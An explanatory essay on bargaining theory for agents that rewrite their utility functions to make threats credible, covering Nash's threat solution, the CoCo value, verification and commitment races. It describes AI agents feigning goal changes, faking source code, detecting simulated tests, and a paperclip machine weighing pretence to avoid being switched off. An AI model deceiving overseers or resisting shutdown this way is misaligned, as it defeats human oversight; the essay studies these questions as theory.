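With its original function, the agent would not spend $5 on this once the talks had failed, so the other side would put both fallbacks at 0 and insist on $50. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists Nash's 1953 paper among the analyses that assume credible commitment is possible, which removes this problem. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in a 1972 passage quoted in Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), include the same assumption in their definition of variable threats. A bargaining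 situation has variable threats if each player can choose a way of retaliating and "can commit himself" to use it should the talks fail. The threats are fixed if the situation itself determines what happens without a deal.

If nothing else enforces the threat, the agent can enforce it by rewriting its own utility function. If it adds a penalty of more than 5 for backing down, it will prefer to carry out the threat when the talks fail, so the other side has to take the fallback of −25 seriously.

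Repeated dealings can also make threats credible. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) strengthen the case for Nash's solution by formalising a suggestion he made but did not pursue about how to choose among the equilibria of his game. They then apply the same reasoning to two players who meet indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off setting. Rewriting its utility function should therefore matter most to an agent that bargains with somebody only once.

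### When the talks may fail

In Nash's theory the parties always agree, so the agent never has to carry out its threat. Real talks can break down, for instance because the two sides have different ideas of what each will accept. Let b be the chance of a breakdown once the agent has made its threat. The agent gets 60 if they agree and −5 if they don't, so its expected value by U is 60 − 65b. If agreement at $50 was otherwise certain, the rewrite raises this expected value only if b is below 2/13, about 15%.

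That limit is much stricter than the 5/8 in the deterrence game, where the agent faced certain attack and had only 5 points to fall back on. In this bargain, the agent already has a good deal and risks losing it for an extra $10. If the talks had a 10% chance of failing even without a threat, the agent would expect only $45 without one, and it could accept a risk of up to 3 in 13.

The chance of failure also affects which threat is best. Suppose the agent could instead threaten something that would cost it $40 and the other side $70. Under Nash's formula this threat is better, since it gives the agent 50 + 15 = 65. But a breakdown would leave the agent with −40, so its expected payoff is 65 − 105b. If b is above 12.5%, the agent does better with the milder threat.

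Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, models bargaining that can break down. Each side chooses how tough to be, which affects both its share and the chance that the talks collapse. The two sides end up with equal shares, because a side with a larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to be tough. The agent that stands to get $60 is in that position, as long as its modified utility function still makes it want to avoid a breakdown.

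### How the form of the rewrite changes the split

A penalty and a bonus that make the agent carry out the same threat can lead to different agreements. Nash considers only the two parties' attitudes towards the possible results. If the agent changes its attitudes and the parties then calculate the split from its modified function U', the change can affect the split directly, as well as making the threat believable.

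If U' adds a penalty of 6 for backing down, the agent carries out the threat after a breakdown and avoids the penalty. Its fallback under U' is therefore −5, the same as under U, and it gets $60. If U' instead adds a bonus of 6 for carrying out the threat, the agent's fallback under U' is −5 + 6 = 1, while the other side's is still −25. An agreement is then worth 100 − 1 + 25 = 124 more than a breakdown, and the agent gets its fallback plus half of this gain, which is 1 + 62 = $63. Each extra point of bonus adds 50 cents to the agent's share because it makes a breakdown less unpleasant for the agent.

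| Rewrite | Agent's fallback by U' | Agent's share | Loss from a breakdown, by U' | Loss from a breakdown, by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $50 | 50 | 50 |
| Penalty of 6 for backing down | −5 | $60 | 65 | 65 |
| Bonus of 6 for carrying out the threat | 1 | $63 | 62 | 68 |
| Bonus of 40 for carrying out the threat | 35 | $80 | 45 | 85 |

As the bonus grows, the agent loses more from a breakdown by its original function, U, but minds a breakdown less by its modified function, U'. Suppose an agent with the bonus of 40 could press for another $5, with an 8% chance that the talks collapse. By U', pressing is worth 0.92 × 85 + 0.08 × 35 = 81, which beats the 80 it already has, so it presses. By U, the same gamble is worth 0.92 × 85 − 0.08 × 5 = 77.8, a loss of 2.2. An agent with the penalty would turn down such a gamble, because asking for $65 has an expected value of 59.4 by either function,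 less than the 60 it already has. The bonus removes part of the restraint on which Rasmusen's argument relies. If the bonus is above 105, the agent prefers a breakdown to receiving the whole $100, and the two can't agree unless the other side adds money of its own.

The extra $3 or $20 also depends on the other side accepting the bonus as a genuine preference that deserves weight in the split. The other side could reply that the agent acquired its taste for carrying out threats the day before, and offer $60, arguing that this amount already reflects what each would lose. Nash's theory doesn't support that reply, because the origin of an attitude makes no difference in it.

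An agent can also rewrite its utility function to change which deals it will accept, without changing what happens if bargaining fails. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must divide $100 or get nothing, one of whom would suffer an enormous disutility from receiving less than 80%. The other will probably agree to give it at least $80, since $20 is better than nothing. Neither agent has threatened damage, so a breakdown leaves the first with 0 rather than −5. Measured by U, its expected payoff is 80(1 − b), which is more than $50 as long as b, the chance of breakdown, is below 3/8. On these numbers, the agent does better by refusing low offers than by threatening harm. But Ultimatum Game experiments have found that people often reject offers as low as $20, and if both agents had made the same change, both would get nothing. Miller and colleagues say we should be very uncertain about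 which modifications would help an agent in negotiations, because the range of possible negotiations is so large.

In a bargain over $100, refusing less than $80 gains an agent less than having a fallback worth $80. An agent that would get $80 even if the talks failed would receive $80 plus half of the remaining $20, or $90. An agent that merely refuses anything lower gets $80. A fallback of $30 would raise its share from $50 to $65, while refusing less than $30 would change nothing, because an equal split already gives it more. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, apply this distinction to bargains among several parties. Their solution subtracts each individual's fallback before multiplying the gains, as Nash's does, but treats a group's threat to leave only as a limit on the agreement.

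### The CoCo value

Nash's two-stage procedure requires the players to work out which threats are best. Kalai and Kalai give a single formula for this when two players have full information and can pay each other money. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. For these games, it equals Nash's threat solution and the solutions that Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal had reached by other methods.

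Let A be the payoff of the first player and B the payoff of the second. Kalai and Kalai split every outcome into a shared part and a rival part:

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2
B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The players have the same interest in the shared part, so they pick the outcome that makes it largest. In the rival part, whatever one gains the other loses. They calculate the value (A − B)/2 would have if the first player did its best to raise it and the second did its best to lower it, but they don't actually play this contest. The first player's CoCo value is the largest shared part plus this value, and the second player's is the largest shared part minus it.

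Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with a game in which only one player has a choice. She can decline to act, which leaves both players with $0, or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and gives the other player $3. The shared part is 0 if she declines and (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 if she sacrifices. The rival part is 0 if she declines and (−1 − 3)/2 = −2 if she sacrifices, so in the contest she would decline. The CoCo value is therefore 1 + 0 = 1 for each player. She makes the sacrifice, the other player pays her $2, and both end up with $1.

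In the $100 example, the largest shared part is 50. The agent wins the contest by carrying out its threat, which gives it (−5 + 25)/2 = 10. The agent therefore gets 50 + 10 = 60 and the other party gets 50 − 10 = 40, the same result as before.

In the deterrence game, the CoCo value gives the agent less than rewriting its utility function would. If the scores are read as dollars, the largest total is $10, when the rival refrains, so each side's equal share is $5. In the contest, the rival attacks and the agent retaliates, which shifts (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 from the rival to the agent. The agent therefore gets 5 + 3.5 = $8.50 and the rival gets 5 − 3.5 = $1.50, which the agent pays it to stay away. If only the agent could bind itself, it would deter the attack and keep all $10. It gets less here because the CoCo value measures what threats are worth when both sides can enforce them, so the rival's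 threat to attack is binding too.

Kalai and Kalai derive the value from axioms of efficiency, fairness and stability. They recommend it to an arbitrator, or to players who want to settle a dispute themselves, but don't claim that it describes how people actually bargain. They think such a recommendation is needed because games with contracts and voluntary commitments usually have many equilibria. The power to bind oneself does not by itself determine who gets what, so the players need some further reason to expect one division and not another.

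The formula also requires that the players can transfer money and value it on a common scale. It covers only two players, because the value of the contest is defined only for two. Kalai and Kalai extend it to players with private information, but only where everybody can check that information after the game. They could check a weather forecast this way, but not how much somebody enjoys a painting.

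### Solutions that depend less on threats

Dividing gains by the CoCo value gives people a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives the example of a player who acquires an option that he doesn't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option raises his CoCo value by $500, so he can demand that much for leaving it unused.

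Avoiding this result requires dropping one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, and Diffractor picks the axiom that a player never loses by gaining more options. The game of chicken shows why this axiom is doubtful. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve for him. If he is given a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time, and he does worse. People may give way to somebody who cannot do otherwise through no choice of his own, but that doesn't mean they should concede as much to somebody who has other options and chooses to be dangerous.

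Diffractor therefore proposes a different fallback, in which each player's action is his best response to the other's if there is no deal. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, a player picks his threat because he expects the other to give in to it, and would regret the choice if the talks failed. The players then split the gain over the new fallback equally. Diffractor suggests using correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate through a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from the action the signal assigns him. These are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

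In the $100 example, an agent with its original utility function would not spend $5 to hurt the other side after the talks had failed. Its best response is to do nothing, so under the proposal both fallbacks are 0, each side gets $50, and an empty threat gains nothing.

Under the new rule, an agent can get the $10 back by rewriting itself. If it adds a penalty of 6 for backing down, carrying out the threat becomes its best response, so the fallbacks return to −5 and −25 and the split to 60 and 40. The same penalty would have gained it nothing under the CoCo value, which already treats the threat as binding and so gives the agent the $10 without a rewrite. A commenter on Diffractor's post says that an equilibrium fallback gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, but doesn't think this is a very strong objection, since agents may gain by changing their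 preferences in any case. For example, the bonus of 6 raises the agent's share from $60 to $63 even under the CoCo value.

Threats that a player loses nothing by carrying out are another weak point. Such a player is indifferent between hurting the other player and not, so hurting the other is a best response even without rewriting his utility function. In Diffractor's example of the $1,000 threat, only some of the permitted fallbacks include the harm. The outcome then depends on how the players choose among them, and Diffractor says he has no principled way to choose.

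Diffractor leaves open a second problem, in bargains among more than two players. A standard method for these is the Shapley value, which gives each player a share based on how much he adds to the groups he might join. Using it requires knowing what each group could obtain by itself, which depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight among themselves or unite against the group. He offers the whole scheme as a possible way forward and asks readers for better ones.

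The same commenter doubts that threats should be dismissed on the ground that a player makes them only because he expects the other to give in. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, might choose to drive straight in a game of chicken if bargaining fails. It would then do so without changing its utility function, so its threat would be real even though driving straight would not be a best response at that point.

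Another suggestion in the comments is to set the fallback at whatever actually happens when talks fail. The commenter notes that nobody observes this if the parties always agree, and proposes relying on the talks that do break down. In those talks, agents with their original utility function would back down, while rewritten agents would carry out their threats. In the $100 example, this would support a demand of $50 by an original agent and $60 by a rewritten one.

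## What others must be able to observe

An agent that has rewritten itself can hold out for $60 only if the other side knows what kind of agent it faces. The rival responds to what it believes about the agent, and a rewrite it can't see doesn't change that belief. In the deterrence game, a secret rewrite loses the agent 3 points if the rival attacks and makes no difference if the rival doesn't. A rival that understands this has good reason to assume the agent hasn't secretly rewritten itself. Surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats towards a harmless target, also work only if the people making threats know about them.

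### How sure the rival has to be

The rival refrains only if it puts the probability of retaliation above 4/9, or about 44%. Suppose that 20% of the agents it might face have rewritten themselves as retaliators, and that it can test an agent before deciding. The test passes 90% of the rewritten agents and 30% of the others. Out of 100 agents, 18 rewritten ones and 24 others pass, so an agent that passes will retaliate with probability 18/42, or about 43%. This is just below the threshold, so the rival attacks whatever the result.

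If the test wrongly passed only 10% of the others, 18 rewritten agents and 8 others would pass. The probability that a passing agent was rewritten would then be 18/26, or 69%, and the rival would leave the passing agents alone. The table compares these two tests with one that never fails a rewritten agent. All the numbers are invented, and the scores are calculated using U.

| Rewritten agents that pass | Others that pass | Chance of retaliation after a pass | Average score if rewritten | Average score if not |
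|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 45% | 10 | 6.5 |

So a small change in the evidence can make a large difference to the agent. A rewrite loses the agent 3 points at 43% and gains it 3.5 points at 45%.

The test must be more accurate when retaliators are rarer. If only 1 agent in 100 had rewritten itself, and the test passed 90% of rewritten agents, the rival would believe the result only if the test passed no more than about 1.1% of the others. Less proof is needed when the threat is more destructive. If retaliation left the rival with −36 instead of −5, it would refrain whenever the probability of retaliation was above 10%. If more than 1 agent in 10 had rewritten itself, the rival would therefore leave them all alone without testing them.

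### When observation is slightly faulty

In the second row of the table, an agent gains 3.7 points by rewriting its utility function, so more agents would do it and the share of retaliators would rise above 20%, though it is less obvious where it would stop. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses its advantage if its choice is observed with even slight noise.

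The deterrence game gives a similar result if rewriting also lowers the agent's payoff from its other choices by half a point. A rival that is sure the agent has kept U will treat a pass on the test as an error and attack, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting. A rival that is sure the agent has rewritten itself will treat a failure as an error and refrain, so the agent does better to keep U and avoid the half-point loss. Only the first belief can last, because the second gives the agent a reason to make it false. The argument applies to any test that sometimes errs in both directions, however rarely.

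Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. The deterrence game has a mixed equilibrium too. With the test in the second row, the agent rewrites itself with probability 88%, and the rival refrains always after a pass and 86% of the time after a failure. The agent then averages 9.39, compared with 9.5 if the test were perfect. With an error rate of 1% in each direction, it would average 9.49.

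The same game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the agent rarely rewrites itself and averages only 5.26. Game theory therefore doesn't settle whether a slightly faulty test preserves nearly all the benefit of a rewrite or nearly none. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) studied Bagwell's game under many models of evolution and learning, and the outcome without the first-mover advantage was possible in almost all of them. Players who learn by experience may therefore reach that outcome, but need not.

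Costly observation causes a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to see the first player's move, payoffs are the same as if it could see nothing. If the rival is already sure what it will find, it has no reason to pay to look, and if the agent expects nobody to look, it has no reason to rewrite itself. With 20% retaliators, the test in the second row is worth 0.58 points to the rival, because it prevents attacks that would lose the rival that much on average. The test in the first row is worth nothing to the rival, which would attack after either result. An agent that wants the rival to see its new function should therefore cover the cost of the inspection.

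### Preferences that spread by evolution

Economists have studied the same problem with evolution in place of deliberate choice. In the indirect evolutionary approach, people act on their subjective preferences, but their material payoffs determine how quickly those preferences spread. The material payoffs correspond to U and the subjective preferences to U'. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used such a model to ask which tastes would help people bind themselves to actions that they will later find unattractive. His example of an observable taste is the blush. It may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush helps in deals that require trust.

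Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied how stable outcomes depend on whether people can see each other's preferences. In their model, people are randomly paired to play a game, and each sees the other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. If they always see them, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they never do, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one where anyone who departs from it alone does worse) is stable.

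An invented Prisoner's Dilemma shows why others must be able to observe a player's utility function. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 4. At first everybody is selfish and defects. Then a few newcomers arrive who want to cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. If they can recognise each other, they get 3 with one another and 2 with everyone else, so they do better than the selfish majority and spread. If they can't, any who cooperate will mostly meet defectors and get 1, so they die out.

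Recognition doesn't have to be common for this to work. If each newcomer recognises another only one time in ten, two newcomers still average 2.1 when they meet, because receiving help gains more than giving it loses. *A note on evolution of preferences* cites Dekel and colleagues' finding that even a very small chance of seeing the other's preferences fully can upset a strict equilibrium, but shows that a signal carrying almost no information leaves every strict equilibrium stable, however often players receive it. Newcomers relying on such a signal would waste most of their help on strangers. For an agent with a new utility function, this suggests that occasional conclusive inspections are more useful than constant vague hints.

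These models assume that nobody can deceive others about their preferences. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Greater cognitive ability uses up resources, but in some encounters it lets people mislead less able opponents. In the other encounters, both people see each other's preferences. An outcome in which nobody randomises is then stable essentially only if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such outcome, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium and mutual defection is not efficient. They also find outcomes in which people with different abilities to deceive continue to coexist, so evolution does not always eliminate deceivers.

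All of this concerns which preferences survive in a population. An agent that deliberately rewrites itself can adopt a preference without waiting for it to spread, but it still needs others to recognise that preference.

### Ways of showing the modified function

The most direct way for an agent to show others its utility function is to publish its code, though the function may be hard to find there. Hadfield and Koh point out that machine learning routinely produces AI agents whose goals are opaque even to the people who build them. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent wanting others to know its utility function could rewrite its code to make the function more obvious, and they expect many agents to settle on functions that are easy to verify. This conflicts with the advice to keep a rewrite narrow. A penalty with forty exceptions for reasonable settlements is safer for the agent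 than a flat penalty for conceding, but it is harder to check because a rival has to make sure that none of the exceptions covers its own attack.

Published code also proves little unless the agent runs it. In the online discussion *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one commenter argues that an agent could fake any source code it sent as proof, and that it gets harder for either side to prove its values as both become more advanced. He concludes that they will always suspect each other. The reply is that an agent knows far more about a successor it builds itself, because it can build the successor in a virtual machine and examine it there.

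Two agents that distrust each other might build a new agent together. They would bargain over its design, build it where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources to it and then shut themselves down. Neither would need to read the other's code. The doubtful commenter objects that the shutdown step invites cheating, since each agent would like the other to shut down first. The gradual handover is meant to address this, but nobody in the discussion offers a design in which cheating never benefits the cheater.

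A trusted evaluator could help an agent that doesn't want to publish everything. Miller and colleagues imagine a community of agents that submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring, along with mutual simulation and transparency, among the research directions for problems of commitment between AI systems. Both sides must then trust the evaluator, and each must still make sure that the other has submitted the code it really runs. Asking for an evaluation can also reveal information. In the online discussion, one participant proposes that two sides agree in advance on how to check a claimed military secret, and that its owner receive a larger share if the check succeeds. Another objects that merely mentioning the secret gives the opponent useful information.

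A rival could also simulate the agent, attack the simulation and watch how it responds. Hadfield and Koh describe a growing literature on programs that choose their moves by predicting each other this way. The method works only if the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation. If an agent with U recognised the attack as a test, it would retaliate, because retaliation in a simulation doesn't hurt it and may prevent a real attack.

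The remaining evidence is past conduct. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent watched by others of similar intelligence would constantly reveal some of its values. It could hide them by acting against them, but it would miss opportunities by doing so, and only random behaviour would give no clues. An agent spread across light-years would find this pretence especially hard to coordinate. Even an agent with no present rivals might therefore consider how its conduct will look to somebody it meets later. Miller and colleagues suggest that how an AI treats life on Earth could become evidence for other powerful agents it encounters in space.

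Past conduct is weaker evidence about an agent that can rewrite its utility function, since it may have acted under a function it no longer has. Miller and colleagues reply that observers can partly predict the changes, because the agent makes them to influence observers. Deterrence is also hard to judge from conduct because a threat that works is never carried out. Ten peaceful years look the same whether the agent would have retaliated or conceded, and a rival can learn which only by attacking.

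### Feigned changes

Judged by its original utility function, an agent does best if others believe it has rewritten that function when it hasn't. In the deterrence game, an agent that successfully feigns a rewrite gets 10, the same as a real retaliator. If the rival attacks anyway, the pretender concedes and gets 5, while the real retaliator gets 2. A real rewrite is therefore the better choice only if it convinces the rival more often than a feigned one would. Miller and colleagues conclude that observers will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and that many kinds of agent will put effort into supplying it.

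A test can make a real rewrite worthwhile even if it misses most pretenders. If real retaliators pass 90% of the time and passing protects them, they average 9.2. Pretenders who pass 80% of the time average 9, so the agent would rather make the real change. But this test would persuade hardly anybody. If 20% of agents were real retaliators and the rest were pretending, an agent that passed would have only a 22% chance of retaliating, and the rival would attack. The rival would believe a pass only if more than about 42% of agents were real retaliators before the test.

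Observers who can't tell which displays are feigned have to discount them all. For example, a rival that takes a display at face value might be 60% sure of retaliation and hold back. If it thinks a third of such displays are feigned, it is only 40% sure, and it attacks. Agents that really have changed then lose their protection along with the pretenders, so they would benefit from stricter tests, even if they had to give something up to pass them.

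In the short story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, a machine wants to make paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of switching it off. It considers only pretending to care about them, but calculates that they might well catch it, which would mean fewer paperclips. It therefore changes its goals, and when the programmers still suspect a trick, it makes the code for those goals easier to read. A more capable machine might estimate a lower chance of being caught and choose to pretend.

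According to Ao and Wu (2026) in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the economists Robson and Samuelson argue that successful signals of a trustworthy character attract mimics, who make the signals less informative, and that this may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. If so, a method of verification might protect agents only until others learned to pass it.

### What silence gives away

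Better methods of verification also affect agents that don't use them. Miller and colleagues' comparison with an honesty spell suggested that others would distrust anyone who declined a visible rewrite, and a variant of the deterrence game shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 50 of 100 agents would retaliate and nobody can tell which. The rival attacks only if the chance of retaliation is below 44%, so it leaves all of them alone. A reliable inspection then becomes available, and 11 of the retaliators take it. Of the 89 agents left, 39 would retaliate, which is just under 44%, so the rival now attacks anyone who hasn't been inspected. The other 39 retaliators then have to take the inspection too, after which any agent that hasn't taken it must be one that would concede. The agents' average score falls from 10 points before the inspection existed to 7.5, because the rival now attacks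 the half that would concede.

Miller and colleagues call this process unraveling. In their castle example, it defeats the honest defender, whose silence reveals that the castle is weak.

More grades of strength don't help the honest defender. If castles are graded from 1 to 10 and the attacker judges a silent castle by the average grade of all silent castles, a defender with a grade of 10 gains by announcing it. That lowers the average of the silent castles, so a defender with a grade of 9 gains by speaking too, and so on down to the weakest. A known liar avoids this because its announcements carry no information, so its silence doesn't either.

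An agent would therefore like to show that it will carry out a threat without revealing everything else about itself. An evaluator that revealed only the agent's utility function would keep the castle's strength secret, as long as that function did not forbid lying about it. If the function did forbid such lies, others could infer the castle's strength from the defender's silence.

### AI agents as visible commitments

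People may soon be able to make some of these commitments by choosing which AI agent acts for them. Hadfield and Koh note that someone who delegates a negotiation usually wants a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than they are. The choice of temperaments is limited among human delegates, while an AI agent's preferences could in principle be set much more freely. But AI agents are opaque, so it is hard to know whether one has the intended preferences.

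Ao and Wu analyse what happens if others can see the choice. In their model, randomly paired people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, each through an AI agent. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also defect. The moral AI works by removing an option, without needing preferences of its own or changing its user's. Some users are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other player, but defect if they expect defection. Users can see which AI the other person has chosen, but not whether that person is selfish.

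In Ao and Wu's example, a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. Conditional cooperators get a further 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Without AI, everyone defects if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators. With AI, some cooperation is possible if they make up more than a sixth. If they make up a third, the paper's formula implies that 60% of them choose the moral AI, and the other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with those who do.

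Selfish users respond by exploiting them. In the same example, users of the moral AI earn an average material payoff of 1, the other conditional cooperators 1.4 and selfish users 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, and demand for moral AI falls with it and eventually disappears, because selfish users gain the most from the cooperation it produces. Selfish users can't get around the restriction by choosing the moral AI as a disguise, since they would then have to cooperate too.

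Poorer visibility slows this down and leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. If each player sees the other's AI only half the time, the commitment is worth less, and people stop choosing moral AI once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. Unreliable enforcement has the opposite effect. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, others still trust it enough to cooperate, and its users can occasionally defect against a defector. Moral AI then stays in use until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5%.

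The decline also depends on people having to play whomever they meet. When Ao and Wu let people refuse a partner, in one equilibrium both types choose moral AI and refuse to play anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets a payoff of 3, so the selfish no longer have an advantage. Other equilibria still favour the selfish, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. The argument is purely theoretical. It requires human preferences to change while the technology stays the same, and that change may take far longer than a generation of AI agents lasts.

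The risk that others will exploit a visible commitment applies more to promises than to threats. If a selfish user can see that an AI cooperates with everyone, the user can take advantage of it. A rival can't exploit a visible commitment to retaliate, because it takes effect only if the rival attacks. An AI agent that cooperated only with agents bound in the same way would also be harder to exploit, but it would have to read the other agent's restrictions accurately.

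Existing technology does not yet let others verify an AI agent's commitments. Ao and Wu describe the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, which requires each agent to provide a card describing its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card identifies the system but does not certify what it will refuse to do. Ao and Wu also cite studies showing that a model can sometimes be recognised by its writing style, but this too is only evidence of identity. A counterparty would still need another source to learn how the model behaves and whether its user has found a way around the restriction.

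## When both sides can rewrite

Two agents that have rewritten themselves to refuse anything below $80 out of $100 get nothing when they meet. How often this would happen depends on how often each agent rewrites itself, and each may have to decide without knowing what the other will do. Miller and colleagues don't work out the frequency.

### The $80 demand as a game

Suppose the two agents decide at the same moment whether to rewrite, and only then see each other's functions and bargain. If neither rewrites, they split the money equally. The table lists the agent's share in dollars, then the other side's, each measured by that side's original function.

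| | Other side keeps its function | Other side rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its function | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Agent rewrites | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of chicken. The agent gains $30 by rewriting if the other side doesn't, and loses $20 by rewriting if the other side does. There are two equilibria in which exactly one of them rewrites, but two similar agents that can't consult each other have no way of knowing which of them it should be. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each rewrites with the probability p at which the other does equally well either way:

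80(1 − p) = 50(1 − p) + 20p

This gives p = 0.6. Both agents therefore rewrite 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and in those cases the talks fail. Each agent expects 80 × 0.4 = $32, which is $18 less than the $50 it would get if neither could rewrite. Either agent would still benefit from being the only one able to rewrite.

When only the agent could rewrite, the $80 demand was worth making only if the chance of a breakdown was below 3/8. Now that both sides can, the agent will rewrite as long as the chance that the other side also rewrites is below 3/5. It accepts the greater risk because keeping its function no longer guarantees it $50.

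The same calculation works for any demand d above $50. Each agent rewrites with probability (d − 50)/50 and expects d(100 − d)/50 dollars.

| Demand | Chance that each rewrites | Chance that the talks fail | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |
| $99 | 98% | 96% | $1.98 |

Agents rewrite more often when the demand is larger. An agent that gives way to a demand for $99 gets only $1, so it risks very little by making the same demand itself.

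Evolution can also produce losses this large. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that toughness survives in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, where both sides name the share they want, and may waste almost all of the surplus. In the Ultimatum Game, by contrast, selection eliminates responders committed to rejecting low offers unless the proposer can directly observe the commitment.

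### The advantage of being first

Now suppose the agent rewrites first, and the other side sees this before deciding whether to do the same. The other side gets $0 if it rewrites and $20 if it doesn't, so it keeps its function. The agent therefore gets $60 more by going first than by going second. The other side can make the same calculation, so both have a reason to hurry.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that consequentialists are prone to commitment races. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats even when somebody created the threat just to exploit them. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies,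 but may not when the stakes are high enough. A consequentialist that commits early can then largely control what a later one does.

Whether a commitment comes "first" in Kokotajlo's sense depends on whether the other agent knew about it when making its own choice, not on clock time. Suppose one agent rewrites itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday, but the first agent's message about its rewrite doesn't arrive until Friday. The Monday rewrite had no influence on the Wednesday one, and both agents get nothing.

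An agent can also learn of a commitment in advance by predicting it. If the agent predicts that the other side will insist on $80, its best reply is to settle for $20, just as if the other side had already committed. And if the other side expects the agent to reason this way, it has more reason to insist. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore put an agent in the second mover's position. Kokotajlo sees the greatest danger in acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate bargain by predicting each other's reasoning. He argues that bluffing is impossible there and that agents are under constant pressure to commit before they have thought for longer. Becoming an updateless agent amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to hurry that step as well.

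For example, the agent might be able to commit today, with a 20% chance that it has overlooked something that will make the talks fail. Or it could study the matter for a month and remove that risk, with a 50% chance that the other side commits in the meantime. Committing today is worth 0.8 × 80 = $64. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = $50. The agent will wait only if the chance of the other side committing first is below 4/15, or about 27%. But the other side may face the same figures, and if both commit today they get nothing.

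Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot or let the pot grow. Together they do best if the game lasts a long time, but each wants to end it just before the other does. He uses the comparison to answer the objection that intelligent agents would foresee a disastrous commitment. They might foresee it if they thought for long enough, but the race gives them a reason to commit while they still know too little.

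In his example of a disaster, neither side has to be greedy. Two artificial agents each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into war.

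The two standards give different answers if the $100 example is changed so that a rule prevents the second agent from receiving more than $50. Nash's solution is still $50 each, because the rule allows that split and it gives the largest product of the two shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received. Those maximums are now $100 and $50, so each agent gets two-thirds of its maximum, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If the first agent has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and the second to Nash's, their claims add up to $116.67. Each regards the other's claim as bullying, and neither can give way.

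Kokotajlo later suggested, in discussion of his post, that an agent might keep thinking about bargaining in general but put off thinking in detail about what exploitative opponents will do. It would then get some of the benefit of reflection without learning of commitments it would feel bound to obey. A commenter's cruder proposal was that a driver in a game of chicken put on a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel.

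In the $100 example, a blindfolded agent can't see whether the other side has rewritten. If the other side knows about the blindfold before it decides, the two are back in the simultaneous game, where each averages $32 in the symmetric equilibrium, more than the $20 a second mover gets. But if the other side has already rewritten, the blindfolded agent can get at most $20, and it may rewrite as well and get nothing. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment. The agent gains from it only if the other side finds out in time, so the two could just as well race to put on a blindfold first.

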